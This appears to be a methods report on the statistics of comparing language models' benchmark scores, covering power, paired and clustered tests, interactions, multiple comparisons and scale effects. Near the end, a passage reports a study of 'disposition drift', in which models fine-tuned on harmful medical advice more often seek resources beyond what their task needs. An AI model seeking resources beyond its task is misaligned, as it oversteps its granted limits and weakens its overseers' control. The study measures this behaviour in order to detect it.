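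Settings with the same name aren't necessarily equal, since the maximum effort of Opus 4.7 used 35% fewer output tokens than that of Opus 4.6. A comparison at equal cost avoids this problem, but it should use money rather than output tokens. At $25 per million, the output of Opus 4.7 in Artificial Analysis' tests cost about $1,375 less than that of Opus 4.6. The total bill fell by only about $560, from $4,970 to $4,406, so the input must have cost about $800 more. (These totals leave out discounts for repeated input.)

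Comparing only models' best scores can hide cost savings. Opus 4.8's best score on SWE-bench Pro is 4.9 points higher than Opus 4.7's. But Anthropic also found that Opus 4.8 at its lowest effort matched Opus 4.7 at its highest, which may matter more to a company that pays for thousands of tasks a day.

A test of whether a model is dangerous should use the model's best setting, because an attacker can choose it too. However, a setting can score highest by chance. Opus 4.7 has five effort levels and Opus 4.6 has four, so the newer model gets an extra chance at a high score. Choosing each model's best setting on one set of items and measuring the gain on another removes this advantage.

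## How many items are needed and how to analyse the results

Even with comparable settings, a gain can come from luck. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 items about long documents correctly. Another 100 items of the same kind would be slightly easier or harder, and the model might answer 54 or 66 correctly. An evaluator who wants to know how well the model handles long documents in general has to allow for this variation.

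### Standard error

The standard error is roughly the typical distance between a model's score and the score it would get on an unlimited supply of similar items. If p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of items:

**Standard error of a score = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)**

For 60 correct answers out of 100, the standard error is 4.9 percentage points. In about 95% of tests, the observed score lies within 1.96 standard errors of the true one, so people often report a 95% confidence interval, which here is 60% ± 9.6 points. Halving the standard error takes four times as many items.

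In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) set out these methods for people who test language models and recommended reporting the standard error beside every score. The standard error formula treats the items as a random draw from a much larger collection. That is never quite true, but it is a fair approximation if the items cover the category evenly.

A difference between two scores contains the errors of both. If two models each answer a separate set of 100 items and score about 60%, each score has a standard error of 4.9 points, and the standard error of the difference is √(4.9² + 4.9²) = 6.9 points.

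### Power and the minimum detectable effect

The evaluator also needs a rule for deciding when a difference is too large to attribute to chance. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the models were equally good. By convention, a difference is statistically significant if its p-value is below 5%, which usually means it is larger than 1.96 standard errors. At this threshold, comparisons between equally good models will show a significant difference one time in 20 on average.

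Power is the chance that a test detects a real difference of a given size. If the true gain were exactly 1.96 standard errors, half of all tests would miss it. For 80% power, the usual target, it has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger:

**Minimum detectable effect = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error = 2.8 × standard error**

With separate sets of 100 items, that is 2.8 × 6.9 = 19 points. Smaller gains will often go unnoticed.

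Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) showed in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* that language researchers had often neglected this. They estimated the minimum detectable effect for the tests in GLUE, a popular set of benchmarks at the time. For the smallest test, with 147 items, it was 5.3 points, but papers claimed an average improvement of only 1.7 points. They also estimated that only 46% of the claimed improvements they collected came from comparisons with adequate power.

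Low power also makes significant results misleading. With a standard error of 6.9 points, only a gain above 13.6 points counts as significant. If the true gain is 5 points, any significant estimate must be at least 2.7 times the true gain.

### Giving both models the same items

A paired comparison gives both models the same items and analyses the difference on each one. Suppose an old model scores 40% and a new one 70%, and their answers overlap like this:

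| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 30% | 10% |
| Old model wrong | 40% | 20% |

The gain depends only on the items where the models disagree. Here 40% of items turn from wrong to right and 10% turn from right to wrong, so the gain is 30 points. If u is the share that improve and d the share that get worse:

**Standard error of the gain = √((u + d − (u − d)²) ÷ n)**

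Setting the gain equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for n gives the sample size for 80% power:

**Items needed = 7.85 × (u + d − (u − d)²) ÷ (u − d)²**

For this example, the number of items needed is 7.85 × (0.50 − 0.09) ÷ 0.09, or about 36. If only 15% of items improve and 10% get worse, the gain is 5 percentage points and the number needed is 7.85 × (0.25 − 0.0025) ÷ 0.0025, or about 780, which is about 22 times as many items for a gain one sixth as large.

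Pairing helps because items that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other, and this shared difficulty cancels out. If the 5-point gain were from 60% to 65%, an unpaired test would need about 1,470 items for each model. Pairing helps only a little in the 30-point example (36 items instead of 40) because the models disagree on half of the items.

An evaluator with a fixed number of items can use the formula in reverse to find the smallest gain that the test will usually detect:

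| Items | Models disagree on 25% of items | Models disagree on 50% of items |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 24 points | 35 points |
| 50 | 18 points | 26 points |
| 100 | 13 points | 19 points |
| 200 | 10 points | 14 points |
| 400 | 7 points | 10 points |
| 1,000 | 4 points | 6 points |

The share of items on which the two models disagree is unknown before the test, but a small trial with two other models gives an estimate. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) also gives a rule of thumb, based on more than 100,000 pairs of models. When each model answers each item once, the standard error of the paired difference is usually close to that of a single model's score. For two models that score about 60%, this implies disagreement on roughly 24% of the items. The rule comes from pairs with similar scores, so it will underestimate disagreement when one model is much better.

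### Tests with few items

Many categories have only 20 to 60 items, and the formulas above are less reliable there because they assume that chance errors follow a bell curve. In *Position*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tens of thousands of small evaluations with known true scores. The usual 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time with 100 items, and less often with fewer. Intervals for paired comparisons were also too narrow.

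The formula fails most obviously when a model gets everything right. After 20 correct answers out of 20, it gives a standard error of zero, which implies that the model never makes mistakes. The Wilson interval, an older method for proportions, gives a range of 84% to 100%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either this or a Bayesian interval, which also starts at about 84% here, and provide code for both.

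Miller uses the usual formulas, and for several hundred independent items the two approaches give nearly the same answer. The warning matters more for this report, because splitting a benchmark into categories produces small samples even if the whole benchmark is large.

For paired right-or-wrong answers, Card and colleagues describe McNemar's test, which uses only the items on which the models disagree. Its exact version calculates how often a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as the one observed. In the 30-point example with 36 items, the models disagree on about 18. A split of 13 to 5 has a p-value of 9.6%, so the new model needs to win at least 14 of the 18 to reach significance. That would happen only 72% of the time, so about 50 items would be safer.

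Simulation is the most flexible way to plan a test. The evaluator assumes values for u and d, simulates several thousand sets of results and runs the planned analysis on each. The power is the share of these analyses that give a significant result in the right direction. Card and colleagues recommend trying a range of assumptions, since the true values are unknown.

### The cost of showing that a gain is confined

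To show that a gain on long documents is confined to them, the evaluator has to test the interaction.

Suppose a benchmark has N items, half in each of two categories, and the gain per item has the same standard deviation s (the typical distance from the category's average) in both.

- **Overall gain:** the standard error is s ÷ √N.
- **Gain in one category:** only half of the items count, so the standard error is s ÷ √(N ÷ 2), which is 1.41 times as large.
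- **Interaction:** this is a difference between two such gains, so its standard error is √(1.41² + 1.41²) = 2 times that of the overall gain.

Detecting an interaction as large as the overall gain therefore takes four times as many items as detecting the gain itself, because the standard error falls with the square root of the number of items. Detecting an interaction half as large takes sixteen times as many.

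The statistician Andrew Gelman made this rule well known in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018). He calculates that a study with 80% power for an overall effect has only 10% power for an interaction half as large. The interaction estimates that reach significance are, on average, more than three times the true size.

The multiple depends on how unequal the gains are, as Gelman's 2023 post of the same title explains with three cases. In terms of models, they look like this:

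| Gain in category of interest | Gain in control category | Overall gain | Interaction | Items needed, compared with the overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 15 | 20 | 10 | 16 times as many |
| 30 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 4 times as many |
| 40 | 0 | 20 | 40 | The same number |

Showing that a gain is confined to one category takes the fewest items when the other categories don't improve at all. Even then, an evaluator with only enough items to detect the gain needs more to show that it is confined. In an example from Data Colada, a blog about research methods, a study has 80% power to detect an effect. If a control group of the same size is added and the effect disappears in it, the power to detect the interaction is only 51%. If the effect shrinks by 70% instead of disappearing, each group needs four times as many participants to bring the power back to 80%.

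These multiples assume equal variances, so it is better to calculate with the expected figures. In the 30-point example, the gain has a variance of 0.50 − 0.09 = 0.41. Suppose that in the control category 10% of items change in each direction. The gain there is zero and its variance is 0.20:

**Items per category = 7.85 × (0.41 + 0.20) ÷ 0.30² ≈ 54**

So 54 items per category, or 108 in total, are enough to show that a gain this large is confined. If the control category improves as well, the number rises quickly:

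| Control items that improve / get worse | Gain in control category | Interaction | Items per category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% / 10% | 0 | 30 | 54 |
| 15% / 10% | 5 | 25 | 83 |
| 20% / 10% | 10 | 20 | 138 |
| 30% / 10% | 20 | 10 | 605 |

(All these figures are for gains in percentage points. A later section deals with other scales.)

If long items are much more expensive to run than short ones, the evaluator can save money by using fewer long items and more short ones. Suppose a long item costs 25 times as much because it has 200,000 tokens instead of 8,000. A test with 41 long items and 143 short ones then has the same power as one with 54 of each and costs 17% less.

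For matched items, the evaluator analyses the long and short versions of each base question as a pair, subtracting the gain on the short version from the gain on the long one and then averaging these differences across questions. The spread of the differences gives the standard error. If questions that improve in the long version also tend to improve in the short one, this test needs fewer than 54 base questions.

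The same reasoning applies to the 13.8-point interaction in BioMysteryBench, which compares 23 human-difficult problems with 76 human-solvable ones. If the gain had a standard deviation of 20 points across problems, the interaction's standard error would be 4.8 points and the result would be clearly significant. With a standard deviation of 30 points, the standard error would be 7.1 points and the result would be just short of significance. Adding solvable problems would barely help, because more than three quarters of the interaction's variance comes from the difficult ones.

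### "Significant here, not significant there"

A significant gain in only one category isn't enough to show that the improvement is confined to that category, although it is commonly treated as if it were. Suppose the new model gains 12 points on long documents and 8 points on short ones, each with a standard error of 5 points. The gain on long documents is significant (2.4 standard errors) and the gain on short ones isn't (1.6). But the interaction, which is the difference between the two gains, is only 4 points, with a standard error of 7.1, so these results give almost no reason to think that the gains differ.

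Gelman warned against this in *the difference* (2005), after seeing a political scientist and a psychologist do it. Even very different p-values can be compatible with equal effects. *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) compares a p-value of 0.2, which most people would ignore, with one of 0.005, which most would consider strong evidence. These correspond to effects of 1.28 and 2.81 standard errors. If the two experiments are the same size, the effects differ by 1.53 in those units. That difference has a standard error of 1.41, so it isn't significant.

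The mistake is widespread in other sciences. *Claims of sex-dependent effects in the behavioral and brain sciences* examined 200 articles with such a claim in the title. In 111 of them, the researchers had tested females and males separately and taken the different p-values as evidence of a sex difference. *Reporting and misreporting of sex differences in the biological sciences* found that researchers tested for an interaction in only 29% of the cases where they should have.

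The shortcut is even less reliable when the categories differ in size. With 400 long items and 40 short ones, an equal gain in both could easily be significant only for the long items.

### Running each item several times

A model's score has two sources of noise, the choice of items and the randomness of the answers. Repeated runs reduce only the noise from the answers.

Some published error bars include only the variation between runs on the same items, such as the 0.2 to 1.5 points that Lambert reported. They show how much the score would change if someone repeated the same test, but not how much it would change with new items from the same category.

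Averaging several answers per item helps most in a paired comparison, as Wang shows for HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems:

| Method | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per problem | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged answers | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per problem | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged answers | 2–4 points |

Pairing removes most of the noise from the choice of problems, and averaging removes most of the remaining noise. Pairing helps most when the models are closely related, because the same problems are hard for both. Wang found that, for two versions of a model in training, the noise from the choice of problems was about a sixth of the noise from the answers.

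Miller calculates the effect for a test of 198 questions, assuming that question difficulty is evenly spread and that the two models' chances of success have a correlation of 0.5. Going from one run to ten lowers the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 points. (The calculation contains a slip. These assumptions give a variance of 1/12 between questions, not 1/9, so the figures should be 12.9 and 6.8. The same slip affects his advice that new evaluations have at least 1,000 questions, which comes from a calculation that should give about 730 instead of 969.)

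If the total number of answers is fixed, new items are always at least as good as repeated runs, because they reduce both kinds of noise. Repeated runs are useful when items are expensive to write. The best number of runs follows from the two variances and the two costs:

**Best number of runs = √((answer variance ÷ item variance) × (cost of writing an item ÷ cost of running both models on it once))**

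Under Miller's assumptions, the answer variance of the two models together is four times the item variance. If an item costs 25 times as much to write as to run, the best number of runs per item is √(4 × 25) = 10.

The evaluator should average the runs for each item before calculating the standard error. Ten runs of 36 items still give a sample of only 36 items, and treating them as 360 would make the result look far too precise.

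Miller advises against trying to reduce answer noise with fewer runs by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are. Lowering it changes how the model behaves and can turn answer noise into item noise. In one of his examples, a model with a 60% chance of getting an item right always gets it right at temperature zero, and one with a 40% chance always gets it wrong. The total variance is the same as for a single run at the normal temperature, but averaging several runs can no longer reduce it.

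### Items that share a source

An evaluator learns less from ten questions about a single contract than from one question about each of ten contracts, because a model that misreads the single contract may get all ten questions wrong. Statisticians call a group of questions about the same contract a cluster, and ignoring clusters makes the standard error too small.

Miller measured the effect of clustering on real benchmarks. DROP has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Its standard error was 0.44 points when he treated the questions as independent and 1.34 when he allowed for clustering by passage, so the benchmark is about as informative as 1,000 independent questions. The standard error nearly doubled for MGSM, which has 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages. It rose by only 10% for RACE-H, another reading test.

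If every cluster has m items and the results within a cluster have a correlation of r, the effect is easy to estimate:

**Clustered standard error = usual standard error × √(1 + (m − 1) × r)**

With ten questions per contract and a correlation of 0.3 between questions about the same contract, the standard error is 1.9 times as large as it would be if the questions were independent. A test of 100 questions about ten contracts is therefore about as precise as a test of 27 independent questions. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) proposes planning an evaluation's precision by the number of sources as well as the number of problems.

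In a paired comparison, clusters matter only if the gain varies between them. A difficult contract that lowers both models' scores equally doesn't affect the difference. But if the new model handles tables better, it may improve on every question about a contract full of tables. The evaluator should then calculate the clustered standard error from the differences between the two models' scores on each question.

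The matched items in the warehouse example also form clusters. Fifty base questions with eight versions each give 400 items, but the eight versions come from the same base question, so the safest analysis is to compute one number per base question and use a sample size of 50.

### Testing many categories

An evaluator who compares two models in 20 categories should expect some false alarms. If the models are equally good and the tests are independent:

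**Chance of at least one false alarm = 1 − 0.95^20 = 64%**

Tests that share data are rarely independent, which usually lowers the chance of at least one false alarm. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models. Comparing every pair takes six tests, which would give a 26% chance of at least one false alarm if they were independent, but the simulated rate was 19%. Interactions that use the same control category are similarly dependent, and a chance error in the control result can make many categories look special at once.

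The simplest protection is to name one category in advance and test only that one at the 5% level. The evaluator can choose which correction to apply to the others.

Holm's method keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%. The evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 5% ÷ 20, the next with 5% ÷ 19, and so on, stopping at the first one that is too large. Controlling the false discovery rate is less strict, because it allows some false alarms but aims to keep them to 5% of the reported findings on average. In the usual version, by Benjamini and Hochberg, the limit for the p-value in position k is k × 5% ÷ 20, and the evaluator reports every result up to the last p-value within its limit.

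Here are the five smallest p-values from an invented test of 20 categories. The other 15 are all above 0.05.

| Position | p-value | Holm's limit | False discovery rate limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.0026 | 0.0050 |
| 3 | 0.006 | 0.0028 | 0.0075 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.0029 | 0.0100 |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.0031 | 0.0125 |

Five categories are significant without a correction for multiple comparisons, four when the false discovery rate is controlled, and one under Holm's method. Holm's method suits a claim that must be reliable by itself, such as that a model has reached a dangerous capability, while controlling the false discovery rate suits choosing categories to test again on new items.

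Stricter significance thresholds require more items. The 30-point example needs about 102 items per category to ensure 80% power at Holm's strictest threshold for 20 categories, but only 54 if researchers name the category in advance.

### Pulling noisy categories towards the average

Holm's method and the false discovery rate decide which gains to report, but they don't correct the gains themselves, and the largest of 20 noisy estimates is probably too high. A hierarchical model deals with this by estimating all the categories together. It pulls each category's gain towards the average gain, and pulls harder when the category has few items:

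**Adjusted gain = average gain + w × (category's gain − average gain)**

**w = (true variance between categories) ÷ (true variance between categories + squared standard error)**

Suppose the average gain is 5 points and the true gains have a standard deviation of 5 points between categories. The new model's measured gain is 20 points in each of two categories. One has 25 items and a standard error of 10 points, so w is 25 ÷ (25 + 100) = 0.2 and the adjusted gain is 8 points. The other has 400 items and a standard error of 2.5 points, so w is 0.8 and the adjusted gain is 17 points.

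Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, argue that a hierarchical model can make separate corrections for multiple comparisons unnecessary. The usual corrections widen each estimate's interval without moving the estimate, while a hierarchical model moves the estimates closer together, so noisy categories are less likely to stand out. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) uses the same idea to compare algorithms, though it describes the treatment of multiple comparisons in Bayesian tests as still unclear.

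The hierarchical model tends to underestimate a large gain confined to one category, because it normally assumes that true gains follow a bell curve. If a language model has truly improved by 30 points in one category out of 20 and in none of the others, the variance between categories is about 43. With a standard error of 10 points for each category, the hierarchical model would estimate the 30-point gain as about 10. It is therefore better to test any category named in advance directly, and to use the hierarchical model to rank the rest.

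### Comparing several models

Comparing more than two models multiplies the number of tests again. Mandujano Reyes gave the same 1,497 questions to six small open models, whose scores ranged from 23.8% to 29.1%. Of the 15 pairs, five differed significantly before correction. Three did after correction, both with Holm's method and with the simpler rule of dividing the 5% threshold by the number of tests. He recommends first running one overall test of whether the models differ, and comparing individual pairs only if that test finds a difference. An evaluator with many categories can do the same by first testing whether the gain varies between categories.

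His analysis uses a mixed model, which estimates the differences between language models while allowing for the difficulty of each question and each subject. At first he allowed only for subjects, which loses most of the benefit of pairing, and the standard error of a difference was 1.57 points. Adding the individual questions reduced it to 1.30.

*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a free software library that takes a table with one row per item and calculates paired tests, clustered intervals, sample sizes and corrections for multiple comparisons. Chandrahas used it to check a published ranking of nine models on MMLU, a benchmark with 14,042 questions. Three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models, of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points, weren't significant after Holm's correction for all 36 pairs. Only the total scores were public, so he had to use an unpaired test. With a paired test, more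 of the gaps might have been significant.

The library compares scores rather than gains, but its paired test should also work for an interaction on matched items. The evaluator subtracts each model's score on the short version of a question from its score on the long version, then enters these differences instead of the scores. The test repeatedly reverses the signs of a random selection of the questions' results and counts how often chance produces an interaction as large as the observed one.

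## Telling a real confined gain from a false one

A statistically significant interaction is unlikely to be luck, but it can still mislead. The scale on which the evaluator measures gains can create one, and so can the scoring rule, the models' training, or choosing the category after seeing the results. (Harness faults, covered earlier, can do so too.)

### Percentage points and log-odds

An improvement can look confined to long tasks when measured in percentage points, even if the odds of success, meaning successes divided by failures, rose by the same factor on short ones. Suppose an old model completes 50% of long tasks and 90% of short ones, and its successor completes 80% and 97.3%. The gains are 30 points and 7.3 points, but the odds quadrupled in both categories, from 1 to 4 on long tasks and from 9 to 36 on short ones.

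Statisticians usually work with the natural logarithm of the odds, because multiplying the odds by the same factor then always adds the same amount. If p is the share of successes:

**Log-odds = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))**

Both gains in the example are 1.39 in log-odds, so the interaction on this scale is zero. Conversely, rises from 60% to 70% and from 88% to 98% are both 10 points, but they are 0.44 and 1.90 in log-odds, so there is an interaction only on the log-odds scale.

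Neither scale is the true one. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, give the example of a 100 km drive. The same 10 km/h increase in speed saves 30 minutes when going from 40 to 50 km/h, but only about 14 minutes when going from 60 to 70 km/h.

The psychologist Geoffrey Loftus explained the general problem in *On interpretation of interactions* (1978), using an imagined memory experiment in which recall falls faster in one condition than in another. Researchers would like to conclude that people forget faster in that condition, but they measure correct answers, not the quality of the stored memory. Loftus tried four curves that could link the two. Forgetting was still faster in that condition with two of the curves, equally fast in both conditions with the third, and slower with the fourth.

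An interaction is removable if some change of scale that keeps the scores in the same order can make it disappear. Most confined gains are removable in this sense, but two patterns are not:

- **The new model is better in one category and equal or worse in the other.** No such change of scale can turn a loss into a gain. GPT-5.5's lead over GPT-5.4 on MRCR fits this pattern, since it scored slightly lower at 64,000–128,000 tokens and much higher on the longest inputs.
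- **The categories change places.** If the old model scores 40% on long tasks and 60% on short ones, and the new model scores 70% and 65%, the rise from 40 to 70 contains the whole rise from 60 to 65. It is therefore larger on any scale.

Both patterns could still arise by chance, and the first is no proof if the control category is at its ceiling.

For a removable interaction, the evaluator can calculate the gains in points, in log-odds and as a share of errors removed. If the interaction appears only in points, the new model still completes many more long tasks, which is what a buyer wants to know, but it would be wrong to conclude that the model has improved at something specific to long tasks.

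### Does the BioMysteryBench result survive?

These are the gains from the two pairs of Claude models in the first section:

| Comparison | Problems | Points | Errors removed | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 → 4.8 (May) | Human-solvable | 1.5 | 7% | 0.09 |
| Opus 4.7 → 4.8 (May) | Human-difficult | 15.3 | 20% | 0.71 |
| Opus 4.8 → 5 (July) | Human-solvable | 1.6 | 14% | 0.17 |
| Opus 4.8 → 5 (July) | Human-difficult | 7.0 | 12% | 0.28 |

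The May result holds on all three scales. Its two gains would be equal only on a scale where one point near 80% counted as much as ten points between 25% and 40%. In log-odds, one point near 80% equals only about 1.3 of those points. The July result is much weaker. Its interaction shrinks to 0.11 in log-odds, and Opus 5 removed a slightly larger share of errors on the solvable problems than on the difficult ones.

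Log-odds calculated from average scores can also mislead, because they don't account for how much the problems in a category differ in difficulty. For example, suppose a new model has double the old model's odds of success on every problem. In a category where every problem starts with a 25% chance of success, the score rises to 40%, a gain of 0.69 in log-odds. In a category where four fifths of the problems start at 97% and the rest at 3%, the score rises only from 78.2% to 79.9%, a gain of 0.11. These two gains look almost exactly like the May result, even though the improvement on each problem is the same.

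The solvable problems probably resemble the second case, since Anthropic found that its models solved most of them either every time or never. Results on the difficult set were more mixed. If Opus 4.7 resembled the earlier Opus 4.6 in this respect, and had a 3% chance on the problems it never solved, doubling its odds would have added about 6 points to its score on the difficult set. This effect might explain around a third of the 13.8-point interaction. An evaluator with the result of every attempt can check this by fitting the mixed model described in the previous section, which estimates each problem's difficulty and the gain in each category in log-odds.

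The number of problems is a bigger weakness. The interaction is 0.62 in log-odds. With the two spreads assumed in the previous section, its standard error would be about 0.24 or 0.36, which puts it 2.6 or 1.7 standard errors from zero. The error bars Anthropic published with the benchmark don't settle this, because they reflect only the variation between attempts at the same problems.

A few problems could also account for the whole gain. Opus 4.8 succeeded on about 18 more of the 115 attempts (five at each of 23 difficult problems) than Opus 4.7, so four problems going from never solved to always solved would be enough. Anthropic later removed six of the 23 problems, and its July results don't include Opus 4.7. The May result is good evidence that Opus 4.8 solved more of these particular problems, but only moderate evidence of a larger gain on difficult problems in general.

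### All-or-nothing scores

The previous check changes the scale but keeps the scoring rule, which can itself cause a false finding. In the early 2020s, researchers reported that language models had emergent abilities, which were absent in small models and appeared suddenly in larger ones. In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring rule usually created the jump.

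Their argument uses the p^n formula for long tasks, with the digits of an answer in place of steps. Here are five invented models of increasing size, doing sums with five-digit answers:

| Digits right | Whole answers right | Average number of wrong digits |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.03% | 4 |
| 40% | 1% | 3 |
| 60% | 8% | 2 |
| 80% | 33% | 1 |
| 100% | 100% | 0 |

The last column falls by one at each step, while the middle column stays near zero and then rises sharply. A small test exaggerates the jump. On 20 questions, the second model has an 81% chance of getting none right, in which case it would seem unable to add.

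Schaeffer and colleagues had four GPT-3 models of different sizes multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When the whole answer had to be right, ability seemed to appear suddenly for answers of four or five digits. When the researchers scored the same answers by how many tokens were wrong, the improvement was smooth. When they kept the strict rule but used many more questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. Of the emergent abilities that others had identified in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, more than 92% appeared under two scoring rules, one that requires an exact match and one that marks multiple-choice answers right or wrong.

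The scoring rule can create a jump, but later studies found jumps that it doesn't explain. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) followed models through training and scored them by the probability they gave to the correct answer, which has no threshold. Performance still rose sharply once the models' error at predicting text fell below a certain level. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that models trained to add, differing only in their random starting points, fell into separate clusters of success and failure on longer sums, even under a continuous score.

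*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) raises a practical objection, arguing that the debate is also about what a score means for mastery of the task, not only about its mathematical form. An invoice total with four correct digits out of five is wrong, so the jump is real for someone who needs correct invoices. That person gets far more from the last two models in the table than from the first three.

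To check a confined gain, the evaluator should score the same saved answers by exact match and by partial credit. Suppose accuracy per digit rises from 80% to 90%. Under exact match, one-digit answers improve by 10 points and five-digit answers by 26. The gains still differ in log-odds (0.81 and 1.08), but giving credit for each correct digit makes them equal. If the difference disappears under partial credit, the new model is more useful for long answers because it makes fewer mistakes everywhere. If it remains, the model has probably improved at something that matters more in long answers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends similar checks for any claimed jump, including different prompts and different subsets of the data.

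### Training on the test task

A new model may also have been trained on more questions of the kind used in the test. This differs from contamination, in which the training data includes the test items themselves. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call it "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, and don't regard it as cheating. For example, a developer who adds many multiple-choice questions to the training data will probably raise the model's score on every multiple-choice benchmark.

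In a study of 56 open-weight base models (models without the later training that turns them into assistants), those trained after November 2023 scored 7 points higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, than older models trained with the same amount of computation. They scored 19 points higher on GSM8K, a set of math word problems.

The researchers then gave every model the same extra training before testing it again. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU, and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and the gap between them fell to about half a point on both tests, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

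Two further experiments support their explanation:

- **Creating the gap.** They made copies of older models, gave only the copies the extra training, and compared them with the originals. The copies scored about 9 points higher on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models' lead. Training both groups further on the same data closed the gap again.
- **Changing the format.** On ARC and HellaSwag, two tests of science and common sense, models normally don't see a list of options, and the software checks which answer they consider most likely. Newer models had no significant lead in this format. When the researchers rewrote the same questions as multiple choice, newer models led by 12 and 11 points.

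In the second experiment, the gain was confined to one question format, and an evaluator could easily mistake it for a gain in knowledge. The reverse change, removing the list of options from MMLU, reduced the newer models' lead there from about 7 points to less than 1.

Equal training also changed the rankings. On GSM8K, models moved by an average of nearly 8 places out of 56. Similar effects appeared in 36 instruction and chat models and on five harder benchmarks. These results show how large the effect can be. But all of the models are now old, with Llama 3 and Qwen2 among the newest, so the results don't establish how much of a current model's improvement the effect explains.

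Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare the practice to altitude training before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which gave runners an advantage. The organisers didn't ban it, and other athletes took it up. The researchers likewise want every model to get the same preparation before a comparison. This is hard for outsiders to do with models they can't train, and suitable practice data may not exist. A few worked examples in the prompt are a weaker substitute, but they do show both models what the test requires.

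Varying the format takes less work. If a new model gains 20 points on multiple-choice questions about long documents, the evaluator can ask the same questions without the options, or ask for a short memo that contains the answer. If the gain disappears, it probably came from practice at the format. Held-out questions in the original format won't reveal this, because practice also helps with new questions of the same kind. The IFBench results showed that practice can carry over to unfamiliar types of requirement too, but less completely.

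Whether such a gain counts as real depends on the claim. A company that needs a model to fill in one standard form benefits fully from a model trained on thousands of copies of that form. Anyone who wants to claim from the same result that the model has become better at paperwork in general needs to test it on other forms first.

### The largest gain usually shrinks

If an evaluator tests many categories and picks the one with the largest gain, a retest will usually show a smaller gain. This is regression to the mean. An extreme result tends to combine a real effect with good luck, and the luck doesn't repeat. Suppose a new model has truly gained 5 points in each of 20 categories, and each measured gain has a standard error of 5 points. The largest of the 20 measured gains will be about 14 points on average. A retest of that category will show about 5, like the others.

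Kaplan (2026) provides a real example in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. He studies disposition drift, a change in how readily a model behaves in undesirable ways, such as seeking more resources than its task needs. In a preliminary run, he tested seven kinds of behaviour in a model trained on harmful medical advice. The share of acceptable answers about seeking resources fell by about 18 points (with an interval of about 7 to 30), one of the two clearest changes.

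Kaplan had chosen that behaviour after seeing the result, so he wrote new questions for it. On these, the drop was 12 points, with an interval of 8 to 17, so the effect was real but a third smaller than it had first appeared. The overall score for all seven behaviours in the preliminary run hadn't moved, so he would have missed the effect without selecting categories.

Published highlights deserve the same caution. In its report on Opus 4.8, Anthropic singled out patent questions and clinical-trial questions as the biggest gains on a test of biology research, at 20.5 and 14.5 points. New questions of those two kinds would probably show smaller gains, though not necessarily small ones, because the report highlighted these categories for their results. Categories that the evaluator named in advance don't have this selection problem.

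### Testing the test

Before trusting an evaluation, researchers can check it with a null test and a positive control. The null test compares a model with itself and should find no difference. The positive control compares two models that are known to differ and should find the difference.

Kaplan ran both. For the null test, 40 versions of his models twice answered every question about seeking resources. The two sets of answers typically differed by about 3 points, and the 95% interval excluded zero in 2 of the 40 comparisons, the number expected by chance. If it had excluded zero in 10, the intervals would have been too narrow.

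For the positive control, he trained one copy of a model on harmful medical advice and another on correct advice, then compared the two. The 12-point drop above is the result. Comparing the harmful copy with the original model would have mixed the effect of the harmful advice with the effects of extra training in general. He also varied the dose, meaning the share of the training advice that was harmful:

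| Harmful share of training | Drop with reasoning on | Drop with reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0 points | 5 points |
| 50% | 1 point | 15 points |
| 75% | 1 point | 30 points |
| 100% | 12 points | 43 points |

With reasoning on, the test showed no clear change until harmful advice made up nearly all the training data. Someone who had run only that version could have concluded that a moderate share of harmful advice did not affect the model. A positive control therefore shows only that a test can detect effects of about the same size under the same conditions.

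The same checks work for a confined gain on long documents. For the null test, the evaluator runs the old model twice on all the long and short items and calculates the interaction as if the second run were a new model. The interaction should be close to zero. The second run should take place on another day and, if possible, on other servers, because Kaplan's readings of an unchanged model varied by up to about 3 points between servers.

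For the positive control, the evaluator can create a gain of known size:

1. Take 100 long items and 100 short ones on which the old model scores about 80%.
2. Delete the passage that contains the answer from 25 of the long documents, chosen at random.
3. Treat the old model's results with these damaged documents as the "old" model, and its results with the complete documents as the "new" one.
4. Check that the analysis finds a gain of about 20 points on long items (a quarter of 80) and almost none on short ones.
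5. Repeat with 10 damaged documents, which should produce a gain of about 8 points, to see whether the test can detect a smaller effect.

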